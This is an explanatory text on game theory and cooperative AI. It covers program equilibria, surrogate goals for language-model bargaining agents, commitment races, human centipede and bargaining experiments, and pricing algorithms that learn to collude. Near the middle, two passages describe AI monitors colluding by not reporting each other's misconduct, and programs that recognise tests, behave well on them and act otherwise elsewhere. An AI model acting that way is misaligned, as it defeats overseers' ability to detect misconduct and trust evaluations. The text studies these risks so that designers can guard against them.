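Having the option to commit can leave both drivers worse off. Without it, there is an equilibrium in which each goes straight with probability 1/12. They crash about 0.7% of the time, and each driver's expected payoff is 1.92. Now suppose each can throw out the wheel before seeing what the other does, and they play as before if neither does. In the corresponding equilibrium, each throws out the wheel about 9% of the time. The chance of a crash doubles to about 1.4%, and each driver's expected payoff falls to 1.83.

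Commitments made in small, visible steps are less dangerous. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a form of disarmament in which players take turns giving up options, and each step gives the other player a reason to continue. Disarmament does not always work, and deciding whether it can reach a desirable outcome is NP-hard. If players can also give up the ability to randomise, cooperation is always attainable. Developers could implement disarmament by taking turns adding lines of code that rule out particular strategies.

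### Promises written in code

Software makes conditional commitments easier to make. A developer can write a rule into a program, leave the program to follow it, and publish the code so that others can check the rule before they act.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds, each with a final $10,000 to spend. Both value climate work at 2 units per dollar, and each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. In thousands of units, their payoffs are:

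| | Climate | Own streets |
|---|---|---|
| **Climate** | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| **Own streets** | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with no later round in which to punish defection. But if AI systems manage the funds and donors insist on open code, each system can make its donation depend on the other's program.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave the name "program equilibrium" to a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player submits a program. The programs read each other's code, and each then outputs an action.

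The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, two players who submit it get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 1. Tennenholtz proved a counterpart of the folk theorems for games played only once, showing that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that independent strategies can reach, as long as each player gets at least the minimax payoff.

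The copy test is brittle, since one extra space in the code turns cooperation into mutual defection. Other ways of analysing code have also proved fragile. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the top finishers in a 2013 tournament for such programs ignored their opponents' code.

Another approach is to cooperate only after finding a proof that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs can cooperate without an endless regress in which each waits to prove something about the other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) traces this result to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of *P* exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, so *P* is true. The programs' proof system can prove this conditional statement, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove *P*. The programs therefore cooperate, even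 if different people wrote them in different ways. Andrew Critch extended the theorem in 2019 to searches for proofs of limited length.

A program's default action when it finds no proof matters a great deal. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove its opponent will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. The first cooperates only if it can prove the second will too, so it never cooperates with a defector. It therefore defects, while the second cooperates and gets the worst payoff in the game.

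### Cooperation by simulation

Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find, but running it is easy. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that does the following:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and copy what it does.

When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but every level has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, and each level copies the cooperation below it, so both players get 3.

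A program that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 4ε. This is less than 3 when ε is below 1/2. Defecting only occasionally is a stronger test. A program that defects with probability *d* meets defection with probability (1 − ε)*d*, so it gets

3 + (3ε − 1)*d* − (1 − ε)*d*².

If ε is above 1/3, a small *d* makes this more than 3. With ε = 0.4, for example, always defecting earns 2.6, but defecting one time in six earns about 3.02. Two copies of Oesterheld's program are therefore in equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/3. The 1% that Conitzer and Oesterheld use in their description is well below that limit.

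The program treats any two opponents that behave alike in the same way, however their code is written. With three players, if each program simulates both of the others, the process may never finish because new simulations can start faster than existing ones stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that for small ε the process finishes with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% when ε is 0.01.

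They solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to determine how many levels of simulation to run, and passes its simulated opponents a shortened list so that they run fewer. The simulations then behave like the rounds of an imaginary repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. With this shared list, the programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions, provided each player gets more than its minimax payoff.

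Some cooperation is impossible without shared randomness. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate, while a lone defector gets 14. If two pirates hire lawyers, they can limit everyone to 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects in three quarters of cases, depending on a private random number that stays the same in every simulation. The other two detect this independently, each at most three quarters of the time, so both hire lawyers in at most 9/16 of cases. The first pirate then averages 10.75. If the other two punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages more than 10.6. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that use their opponents' code only by running it cannot sustain full cooperation here without shared randomness.

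Repeated checks can help even then. In another example, Ana can keep $3 or send it to Ben, who receives double. Ben can be fair and return $4, or be greedy and keep all $6. Suppose his program is greedy with probability *g*. If Ana simulates it once and sends the money only after seeing a fair result, he expects 2 + 2*g* − 4*g*². When *g* is 1/4, this is $2.25, more than the $2 he gets by always being fair, so he has a reason to cheat. If she simulates it twice and requires both results to be fair, he expects 2 − 6*g*² + 4*g*³, which is never more than $2, so he no longer gains by cheating.

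Agents can also use language models to read each other's code. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini read one agent's program, write a program for the other in response, and revise it using game results and error messages. In three small coordination games, the agents quickly reached the best outcome. In a grid world where two agents had to collect food together, results were unstable, and the procedure kept the best pair of programs it had found. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with publishing the central idea first.

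This is weak evidence about commitment, because both agents gained from the same outcomes in the coordination games and from joint foraging. The finished programs also did not read each other's code. The language model had read the opponent's code while writing the reply, so changing the opponent's program later would not have changed how the reply behaved.

### Whether a program equilibrium is subgame-perfect

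In a program equilibrium, each player's program is a best reply to the other's. Neither player makes any decisions after submitting a program, so the whole game is the only subgame and every program equilibrium is subgame-perfect.

The action that a program later takes need not be the player's best choice at that point. Suppose Ana and Ben have both submitted Oesterheld's program, but each can overrule it at the last moment. They then face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and the only subgame-perfect outcome is mutual defection. They need commitment to make the promise to cooperate credible, since a player free to choose would carry out the threat to defect anyway. An incumbent whose program fights entrants, by contrast, needs commitment to make its threat credible.

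Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this approach requires the designers to be rational and leaves open how an agent should reason for itself. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, offer one answer by dropping backward induction's assumption that earlier moves would have been the same whatever a player does now. In one of their games, Peter can end play with 0 for both players or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or take 2 and leave him with −1. Backward induction predicts that she would take the 2, so he does not trust her. In Fourny and colleagues' theory, she reasons that if she were going to take the 2, Peter would have predicted it and ended the game. She therefore cooperates, and he trusts her.

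Their equilibrium exists and is unique in every finite game with perfect information and no ties, and no other outcome is better for both players. It requires players to treat their choices as perfectly predictable. A player whom Peter has already trusted still gains by taking the 2 if she thinks he would have trusted her whatever she did.

### When agents can see only part of each other

Few agents can read all of each other's code. A company may let outsiders query its AI system without publishing the system's parameters, and an agent may know only which developer made its counterpart.

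A small chance of exposure can be enough for cooperation. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) considers two firms that each decide whether to sue the other. Suing gains a firm *r* and costs its rival *p*. Each firm believes its plan to sue would leak with probability ε, and that its rival would respond to a leak by suing too. Both firms then refrain if *p*ε is greater than *r*. For example, if suing gains a firm 1 and costs its rival 20, a leak probability above 5% deters both.

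Duclaux and colleagues studied partial transparency between programs. They gave each of eight prisoner's dilemma programs a signal that removed a fraction *t* of its uncertainty about which program it faced. A program cooperated only if its opponent was likely enough to be of a kind it would cooperate with, and a caution setting α determined how likely that had to be. For each combination, they computed the equilibria, then simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common.

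Cooperation appeared suddenly as *t* increased. With α = 0.8 and signals based on the programs' behaviour, every equilibrium at *t* = 0.47 was mutual defection, but at *t* = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With α = 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the signals came from the text of the code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no simulated population settled on it above the threshold.

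These thresholds apply to eight toy programs. Some of the match results also depend on an assumption about an unsolved question on the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not at a single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if each player can change what their program does without changing what the other observes, the equilibria in which nobody randomises have the same outcomes as in the original game. Transparency about everything except the relevant behaviour therefore doesn't change these outcomes. They give the example of testing a program on a fixed set of inputs. If the program can recognise the tests, it can behave well on them and do anything on other inputs.

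Designers sometimes want to prevent agents from cooperating. Developers often have AI systems check each other's work, and for two such systems, "cooperating" can mean that neither reports the other's misconduct. If each is tempted to report, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and the transparency that helps agents sustain cooperation also helps these two sustain collusion. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat what the agents can learn about each other as something for designers to control. An overseer would want to see as much of both systems as possible while letting them see little of each other.

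### Surrogate goals

Some commitments aim to make failed threats less harmful rather than prevent them. For example, a person can give an AI agent a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal meant to get others to direct their threats at something the person does not care about.

Suppose Ben lets an AI agent bargain for him and instructs it to treat Ana burning 1 of her own money as just as bad as Ana spending 1 on the smear campaign. Ana, who can bind herself to carry out threats, can now threaten either:

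| Ana's threat | Agent concedes | Agent refuses and Ana carries out the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Smear campaign | Ana +3, Ben −3 | Ana −1, Ben −5 |
| Burning money | Ana +3, Ben −3 | Ana −1, Ben 0 |

The agent concedes equally often in both cases, so Ana loses nothing by switching to the second threat, and Ben is safe if bargaining fails. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in the agents' instructions that leaves everyone at least as well off, however the original bargaining would have gone. Nobody has to estimate how likely Ana is to make a threat or how often the agent would give in.

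The agent has to respond to the two threats in nearly the same way. If it takes the threat to burn money less seriously than the smear campaign, Ana will prefer the smear campaign, and if it takes the threat to burn money more seriously, Ben will make more concessions. Ana also has to believe that the agent has the new goal. Even then she is indifferent between the two threats, so Ben might make the agent slightly less willing to concede to the smear campaign.

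Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can match their responses in this way. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. Each had an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the model gave in. They tried four methods:

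- a prompt that explained the surrogate goal;
- fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of the desired responses;
- a three-step procedure in which the model detected a threat to burn money, translated it into the ordinary threat, and answered that version in a fresh conversation that did not mention surrogate goals;
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

Fine-tuning matched the responses best, with the three-step procedure a close second and the simple prompt much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects, which the researchers measured in 1,216 further scenarios where money might burn but nobody made a threat. The procedure changed the models' choices there by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning and slightly more than 5 for the simple prompt when the models reasoned step by step.

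The test used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that the three-step procedure produced responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers also had to write the basic instructions carefully, because some models never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless ones. The experiment shows that a model can approximate the required behaviour. It doesn't show that a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat, because the models could only concede or refuse and no opponent chose which threat to make.

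### Agreeing on a commitment, proving it and racing to make it

Program equilibrium also has the problem of choosing among many equilibria. Suppose Ana submits the copy test and Ben submits Oesterheld's program with ε = 0.01. Her program defects because the code differs, and his copies that defection 99% of the time. Both programs therefore defect almost every time, even though each is part of a cooperative equilibrium.

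Equilibria can also be unfair. Ana could submit a program that cooperates half the time if Ben's program always cooperates, and always defects if it doesn't. If Ben accepts these terms, Ana gets 4 and he gets 1.5, which is still more than the 1 he would get from mutual defection.

Either player must also be able to show that the published code is the code that will run, and that nobody can replace it afterwards. Li's model of contracts suggests how much a borrower can lose when investors doubt her commitment. A borrower offers an interest rate, an investor decides how much to lend, and the borrower later repays or forfeits her assets. A borrower with assets known to be worth 0.75 can credibly offer 50% interest and earns 0.25. One with assets known to be worth 0.3125 can credibly offer only 25% and earns 0.1875. If investors cannot tell the two apart, both earn 0.1875 in every equilibrium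 that passes a standard test of what investors may believe after an unexpected offer. If the same reasoning applies to software, a developer who cannot alter a program gains nothing from being unable to do so until others can distinguish that developer from those who can.

Reliable proof creates a different problem. If Ben can verify Ana's unfair program before he chooses his own, his best reply is to accept 1.5. Each player therefore wants to commit first, even before learning what the other wants or has already done. Writers on AI safety call this a commitment race. If both players submit the unfair program, neither program always cooperates, so both defect and each player gets 1. In chicken, the players crash if both commit to driving straight.

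Ben can protect himself by committing first to Oesterheld's program, since Ana then gets 3 by cooperating and only about 1 by insisting on better terms. But this works only if Ana sees his commitment before she makes her own. If she has already committed, Ben gets about half a unit less by refusing to be exploited than by giving in.

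## Experiments with people

Under backward induction, the first player in a centipede game takes the money immediately. McKelvey and Palfrey ran the first experiment to test this prediction. According to Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), 138 students from Caltech and Pasadena City College played for cash over a computer network. Each first mover played each second mover in the session only once, so nobody could exploit what they had learned about an opponent.

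EconPort's *The Centipede Game* reports that 7% of first movers took immediately when the game had four moves, 1% when it had six and 15% when the stakes were higher. Only one student took at every opportunity, and nine never took. The others became more likely to take as the pile grew. One student left with $75 after less than an hour, whereas a first mover who took immediately in all ten games would have left with $7, including $3 for turning up.

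People might pass for at least four reasons, and each suggests a different way to make them take sooner:

| Reason for passing | What should make people take sooner |
|---|---|
| Limited foresight: they do not reason back from the last move | Teaching them backward induction |
| Concern for others: they want the other player to do well too | Keeping the total fixed, so that passing creates no extra money |
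| Doubt: they think the other player may not play rationally | Convincing them that the other player is rational |
| Reputation: they want to look like someone who will keep passing | Preventing the other player from reacting to what they do |

McKelvey and Palfrey proposed an explanation that combines concern for others with reputation. A few generous players always pass, and selfish players imitate them while the pile is small. If 5% of players always pass and everyone knows this, the four-move game has an equilibrium in which even a selfish first mover always passes at move 1. Players who reach moves 2, 3 and 4 then take about 65%, 86% and 86% of the time. A small share of generous players could therefore cause a lot of passing, but the other explanations also predict passing in this game.

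### Chess players

Expert chess players are used to thinking several moves ahead. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69% of highly ranked players took immediately, as did every grandmaster. In a separate laboratory experiment, students came much closer to the equilibrium when they played against chess players. This suggests that students usually pass partly because they doubt that other students will take, since playing against a chess player does not teach a student backward induction.

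Levitt, List and Sadoff (*Checkmate*, 2009) followed the same field design at two American chess tournaments and got almost the opposite result. The first mover could take $4 and leave $1 for the other player. Both amounts doubled with each pass, up to $256 and $64 after six passes. Only 3.9% of the 102 games ended at the first move, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first took the $4.

The same people also played two versions of the race to 100, the game of adding to a running total. The winner got $10 and the loser got nothing, so the players could not gain jointly by cooperating. A player who knows the solution can also win from a winning position without assuming that the opponent is rational.

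When players could add 1 to 9, the second player could always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. In 57% of games, a player reached 10 and made no mistakes from there. When players could add 1 to 10, as in Kaminski's example, only 13% of games were played perfectly from the first move. Many of these players could reason backwards, but a small change in the numbers made doing so much harder.

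Fifteen of the chess players made no mistakes in either race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none took on the first move. Across the whole sample, Levitt and colleagues found no systematic relationship between skill in the races and taking early in the centipede game, so an inability to reason backwards does not explain why these players passed.

### Why the chess studies disagree

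One difference between the studies is that Levitt and colleagues had each pair play all three games together. This probably did not cause the studies' results to differ, because players did not know in advance that they would play more games. Among pairs that played the centipede game before either race, only 1.9% of games ended at the first move.

The players may also have had different expectations about their opponents. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew that they were facing other chess players. Levitt and colleagues kept opponents anonymous and in separate rooms, although players at a chess tournament would probably have guessed that their opponents played chess too.

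Levitt and colleagues suggest that their players treated the game as an opportunity to cooperate. Tournament chess players sometimes agree in advance to draw, or to split their prize money 60–40 whoever wins. One grandmaster explained his choice to pass by saying of his anonymous opponent, "this man is my friend. I can trust him." For this habit to explain why the two studies' results differ, it would have to have been weaker among Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players.

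Both patterns can be rational if players expect them. With these payoffs, passing at the first move is worthwhile if the chance that the second mover will also pass is greater than one in seven. In Levitt and colleagues' experiment, 90% of second movers passed. A grandmaster who is almost certain that another grandmaster will take should take first.

But passing at the first move earns more on average than taking, even if the second mover has a 69% chance of taking. Someone who passed once and took at the next opportunity would get $2 with probability 0.69 and $16 with probability 0.31, or $6.34 on average, compared with $4 for taking immediately. Players who took immediately for purely financial reasons must have expected second movers to take more than 69% of the time.

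### When passing creates no extra money

To test whether generosity explains passing, Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey kept the total payoff fixed in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* (1996). The two players start with equal shares, and each pass makes the division more unequal. Taking immediately is both the equilibrium outcome and the fairest one, and passing can't make both players better off.

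Over half of the games still went past the first move, although Engineering & Science reports that they all ended early. If each share starts at $1.60 and the first mover passes, the second can take $2.00 and leave the first $1.20. If the second also passes, the first can take $2.30. A selfish first mover should therefore pass only if the second has at least a 36% chance of passing, compared with 14% in the original game.

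Fey and colleagues explained both experiments with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when they would lose more, and expect the same of others. It resembles Rosenthal's proposal to treat later moves as uncertain. In this model, a player may pass deliberately, hoping the opponent will make a mistake, so passing can be explained without assuming that players are generous or want to appear generous.

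Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016), in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, compared the explanations by having 151 people choose plans for 16 different six-move games. Subgame perfection predicts immediate taking in every one. The results for four of the games show how much the payoffs mattered:

| How the total changes with each pass | First movers who planned to take immediately | Second movers who planned to take at their first opportunity |
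|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 4% | 19% |
| Stays the same | 22% | 64% |
| Shrinks (first game) | 64% | 71% |
| Shrinks (second game) | 55% | 67% |

Generosity could explain some of this pattern, since someone who wants to maximise the total should pass when it grows and take when it shrinks. Other games in the set made it easier to tell the explanations apart. In some, the total fell and then rose, so someone trying to maximise it would choose a different plan from someone who made mistakes or misjudged the opponent.

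Across all 16 games, quantal response and a model called level-k thinking together explained most of the departures from equilibrium, each for different people. A level-1 player expects the opponent to choose a plan at random, a level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent, and so on. In the game where the total doubles, a level-1 first mover expects an average payoff of 40 from taking at the first opportunity, 125 at the second, 345 at the third and 745 from never taking, and so never takes. A level-2 first mover expects the opponent to take at the last move, so takes one move earlier.

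Iriberri and colleagues found that concern for others played a negligible role, but their experiment could not rule out a mild form. When they let the strength of this concern vary, the best-fitting version predicted almost the same choices as selfish equilibrium play. They also mention an experiment by P. J. Healy that found support for people caring about others' payoffs. Healy asked people how they valued the outcomes and what they expected, but used only games in which passing increased the players' total payoff.

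Reputation also explained little. Participants learned nothing about anyone else's choices until they had finished all 16 games, so they could not build a reputation from one game to the next. They could still have imitated generous players within a single game, as McKelvey and Palfrey had suggested, but a model of that behaviour explained little more.

### What people expect from each other

Most experiments infer people's expectations from their choices. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, asked participants directly what they expected. In 15 rounds of a three-move game, 120 students chose their plans and then predicted their opponents' choices, earning money for accurate predictions. Half played a version in which the players' combined payoff grew as the game continued, and half played one in which it stayed constant.

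Wang chose the payoffs so that a selfish player with the same expectations should make the same choice in both versions. A first mover should pass if they think the second mover has more than a one-third chance of passing, and the second mover should pass if they think the first has more than a two-thirds chance of passing again. Differences in play between the versions therefore had to come from people's expectations, or from something other than their own earnings.

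Wang found both kinds of difference. First movers more often expected the second mover to pass in the version where the total grew. In that version, students also less often chose the plan that would earn them the most given their own predictions. Wang explains this with a model in which some people value a larger total for its own sake and others know that they do. Iriberri and colleagues give concern for others a smaller role, and the two experiments do not settle the disagreement.

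Wang also recorded what second movers believed once they learned that the first mover had unexpectedly passed. They were rarely certain that the first mover was rational and had expected them to pass too. This supports Binmore's objection that players may stop trusting each other's rationality after an unexpected move. But the test was strict, because a second mover who was 95% sure counted as having doubts.

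### Replication and choosing a plan in advance

In *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, Cox and James (2015) repeated the 1992 design and found that play moved towards the equilibrium somewhat faster over the ten rounds. It moved faster still when they raised the stakes or gave nothing to the player who did not take.

In the four-move game, passing becomes riskier if the taker's amounts stay the same but the other player gets nothing. A selfish first mover who passes then gives up a certain 40 cents for a chance at $1.60. To break even on average, the first mover needs the second mover to pass 25% of the time, up from 14% in the original game.

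Some of these experiments had people play move by move, and others asked for a whole plan in advance. Standard theory predicts the same outcome in both cases. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, tested this by having 192 people play six centipede games in three ways:

- **Move by move:** players chose only when play reached them.
- **Full plan:** players chose whether to take or pass at each of their three moves, including moves that their own earlier choices ruled out.
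- **Short plan:** players chose when to take for the first time, or never to take.

On average, games ended at move 3.86 when people played move by move, 3.86 with full plans and 4.00 with short plans. These averages count a game in which nobody took as ending at move 7. The delay with short plans was statistically significant but small. The effect of short plans cannot explain why people pass at all, since they also pass when playing move by move.

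Hu and colleagues had predicted the direction of this effect from a version of level-k thinking. Someone who chooses at random takes at their first move half the time when the options are "take" and "pass", but only a quarter of the time when there are four short plans. A player who expects some opponents to choose at random therefore has more reason to wait when everyone uses short plans. The model was worse at predicting which games would show the largest effects, and it fitted better when Hu and colleagues also allowed for mistakes.

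### Bargaining

If both players in the ultimatum game care only about money, the proposer should offer almost nothing and the responder should accept. A 2004 review by Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders refused about 16% of offers.

Neither limited foresight nor doubts about the proposer's rationality can explain a refusal, because the responder moves last and only has to compare the offer with zero. Anonymous games played once also leave little scope for reputation. Refusals are therefore stronger evidence than passing that people care about more than their own earnings, though this can include anger at an unfair offer as well as generosity.

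The last move of a centipede game isolates the same motive. In Levitt and colleagues' experiment, seven of the 19 players who reached it passed, which reduced their own payoff from $128 to $64 and raised the other player's from $32 to $256. Some may have passed by mistake, but two of the seven had played both races perfectly.

Proposers' offers are harder to interpret, because a selfish proposer who fears refusal will also offer a large share. Christoph Engel found in a 2011 review that people gave away about 28% on average in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. Fear of refusal therefore probably explains only part of the typical ultimatum offer.

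*Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) studied a bargaining game in which two players had up to three rounds to divide $5. The amount halved after each rejected offer. The players took turns proposing, so the first proposer would also make the offer in the third round and could keep nearly all of the remaining $1.25. To avoid reaching that round, the other player would have to offer about $1.25 of the $2.50 available in the second round, and would keep the other $1.25. The first proposer should therefore open by offering about $1.25 and keep $3.75.

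The amounts available in each round were hidden on a computer screen until the player chose to look at them. People who use backward induction need to study the later rounds to work out their first offer. The participants generally did not look at the amounts in the order, or for as long, as this would require. Their average offers also changed with the opponent and with training, as Johnson and colleagues report:

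| Situation | Average first offer |
|---|---|
| Playing another person | $2.11 |
| Playing a robot known to follow the subgame-perfect equilibrium | $1.84 |
| Playing the robot after instruction in backward induction | $1.22 |

Replacing the human opponent with a robot lowered offers by 27 cents, and instruction lowered them by another 62 cents. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* attributes most of the departure from equilibrium to limited computation and some of it to fairness. Fairness may not explain all of the 27-cent drop, because a robot known to follow the equilibrium also removes doubts about how the opponent will respond.

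Trained participants did not play the equilibrium against everyone. When they bargained with untrained participants, offers ended up about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. This may have been sensible, since an untrained person might refuse $1.25.

Limited foresight persists with larger prizes. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) analysed more than 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right*. Three contestants take turns spinning a wheel once or twice, and the highest total that does not exceed one dollar wins. The first contestant has to consider both later players when deciding whether to spin again, but many seemed to think only about beating the next player.

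### Learning in repeated games

People who play a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds often cooperate at first and defect near the end. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel combined data from earlier experiments with a new one. They found that with experience, people settled on plans to cooperate until a particular round, as long as the other player did too. As people played more games, pairs that had established cooperation ended it earlier.

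The payoffs used in earlier sections show why this process can be slow. Suppose Ana plays ten rounds with Ben, who plans to cooperate through round 8, defect in rounds 9 and 10, and defect from then on if she defects first. Her total depends on when she starts to defect:

| Ana first defects in | Ana's total |
|---|---|
| Round 1 | 14 |
| Round 7 | 26 |
| Round 8 | 28 |
| Round 9 | 26 |

Ana does best by defecting one round before Ben. If he learns and moves his defection to round 7, her best reply is to defect in round 6. Repeating these steps leads towards the equilibrium, but at each step the best reply is far from defecting throughout. Against Ben's original plan, the equilibrium strategy earns Ana only half as much as her best reply.

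Embrey and colleagues also found that payoffs strongly affected how much people cooperated at the start, although the subgame-perfect equilibrium was always to defect. People cooperated more when cooperating was worthwhile even if the other player was fairly unlikely to reciprocate. Iriberri and colleagues note that the presence of people who are cooperative by nature had only a limited effect. Uncertainty about what the other player will do can therefore sustain cooperation among people who mainly care about their own earnings.

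### Planning around people

An AI system that assumes people follow the equilibrium can choose badly even if it calculates perfectly. Suppose such a system moves first in Levitt and colleagues' centipede game. It expects the second mover to take at the first opportunity, so it takes $4. The table shows what each plan would earn on average against second movers who take at the rates observed in that experiment:

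| First mover's plan | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Take at the first opportunity | $4 |
| Take at the second opportunity | About $15 |
| Take at the third opportunity | About $40 |
| Never take | About $69 |

The last figure is the least certain, because only 19 second movers reached their final move. But the system can work out that it should pass at the start without precise estimates, because it only has to judge whether the second mover's chance of passing is above one in seven.

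A model that predicts people's behaviour in one game may not predict it in another. In Iriberri and colleagues' experiment, the equilibrium matched 64% of choices in games where the total shrank, but only 28% in games where it grew. A designer who tested the equilibrium model only on games with a shrinking total would overestimate how well it predicts people's choices when the total grows.

How the system should play depends on the other players as well as the game. If it learned from Levitt and colleagues' players never to take, it would get $2 instead of $4 against someone who takes at the first opportunity, as Palacios-Huerta and Volij's grandmasters probably would. It would also need to keep updating its model of the other players, because people who play repeatedly change their plans.

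## Experiments with learning algorithms and language models

Backward induction gives an action for every history, even those that play never reaches, but an algorithm that learns by trial and error improves its behaviour only in the situations it encounters. Its behaviour elsewhere may be left over from early in training or carried over from similar situations.

Suppose two learning programs play the entry game many times. In an early trial, the entrant comes in, the incumbent fights, and the entrant loses 1. From then on, the entrant stays out and gets 0. The incumbent's program has no further chance to learn that fighting lowers its payoff, so its policy is still to fight if the entrant comes in.

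Random moves during training help because, like the small mistakes in Selten's perfect equilibrium, they give every history some chance of occurring. That chance falls quickly as the number of random moves needed to reach a history grows. If programs make a random move 1% of the time, a history that takes four such moves comes up at most once in 100 million games.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

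In 1993 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined a weaker condition that learning of this kind may reach. In a self-confirming equilibrium:

1. each player's strategy is a best reply to what that player believes about the others;
2. those beliefs are correct at every history that actually occurs.

Beliefs about off-path histories can be wrong. The entrant might stay out because it expects a fight, even though the incumbent would accommodate. These strategies form a self-confirming equilibrium, because the entrant never sees anything that contradicts its belief, but they are not a Nash equilibrium, because the entrant would gain 1 by entering.

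An observer of that market would still see an outcome that some Nash equilibrium produces. With three players, the outcome can be one that no Nash equilibrium produces. Suppose Ana and then Ben can stay in a project or leave it, and each gets 1 if both stay. If one of them leaves, Carl chooses left or right without knowing who left. Ana gets 3 from leaving if Carl chooses right and 0 if he chooses left. Ben gets 3 from leaving if Carl chooses left and 0 if he chooses right. Both stay if Ana expects left and Ben expects right, and because Carl then never moves, neither finds out who is wrong. If both knew Carl's actual probability *p* of choosing right, Ana would stay only if 3*p* ≤ 1 and Ben only if 3(1 − *p*) ≤ 1, which cannot both hold.

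More patient learners test more of their beliefs. Fudenberg and Levine argued in *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2006) that this removes some false beliefs but not others. A patient entrant would try entering, since discovering that a threat is empty would benefit it in every later game. A false belief about what happens two steps off the equilibrium path is more likely to survive, because the player who could test it rarely gets to move there and so gains little from learning whether it is true.

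### Pricing algorithms that punish

The best-known test of how learning algorithms behave off the equilibrium path comes from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello simulated firms that set prices repeatedly. Each firm used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action in each situation. In the main version, two firms each chose from 15 possible prices and remembered only the last round's prices, so each had 15 × 15 = 225 situations to learn about. The firms chose many prices at random at first and fewer as training went on.

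The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. Their profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the joint-monopoly level, although the programs could not communicate and each pursued only its own profit.

High prices alone do not show why neither firm undercuts the other, so the economists waited until the strategies had stopped changing, forced one program to cut its price for a single round, and let both programs carry on. The rival cut its price in the next round. The program forced to cut also kept its price low for a while, much as in Fudenberg and Maskin's mutual punishment. Prices then climbed back over several rounds, and the cut almost always lost money for the firm that made it.

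They also compared the learned strategies with true best replies, which a computer can find for all 225 situations if the rival's strategy is held fixed. On the usual path, the programs often charged exactly the best price and otherwise lost little profit. Exact best replies in every situation, which subgame perfection requires, were much rarer, probably because the programs visited the unusual situations mostly early in training, when their rival was still behaving differently.

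Each program was trained only to increase its own profit, so generosity cannot explain the result. It is less clear whether the result would carry over to real markets, because learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, during which a real market would have changed. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that high prices in such simulations can come from too little exploration rather than from sophisticated strategies. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices fell close to the competitive level when the programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged, by working out what those prices would have earned.

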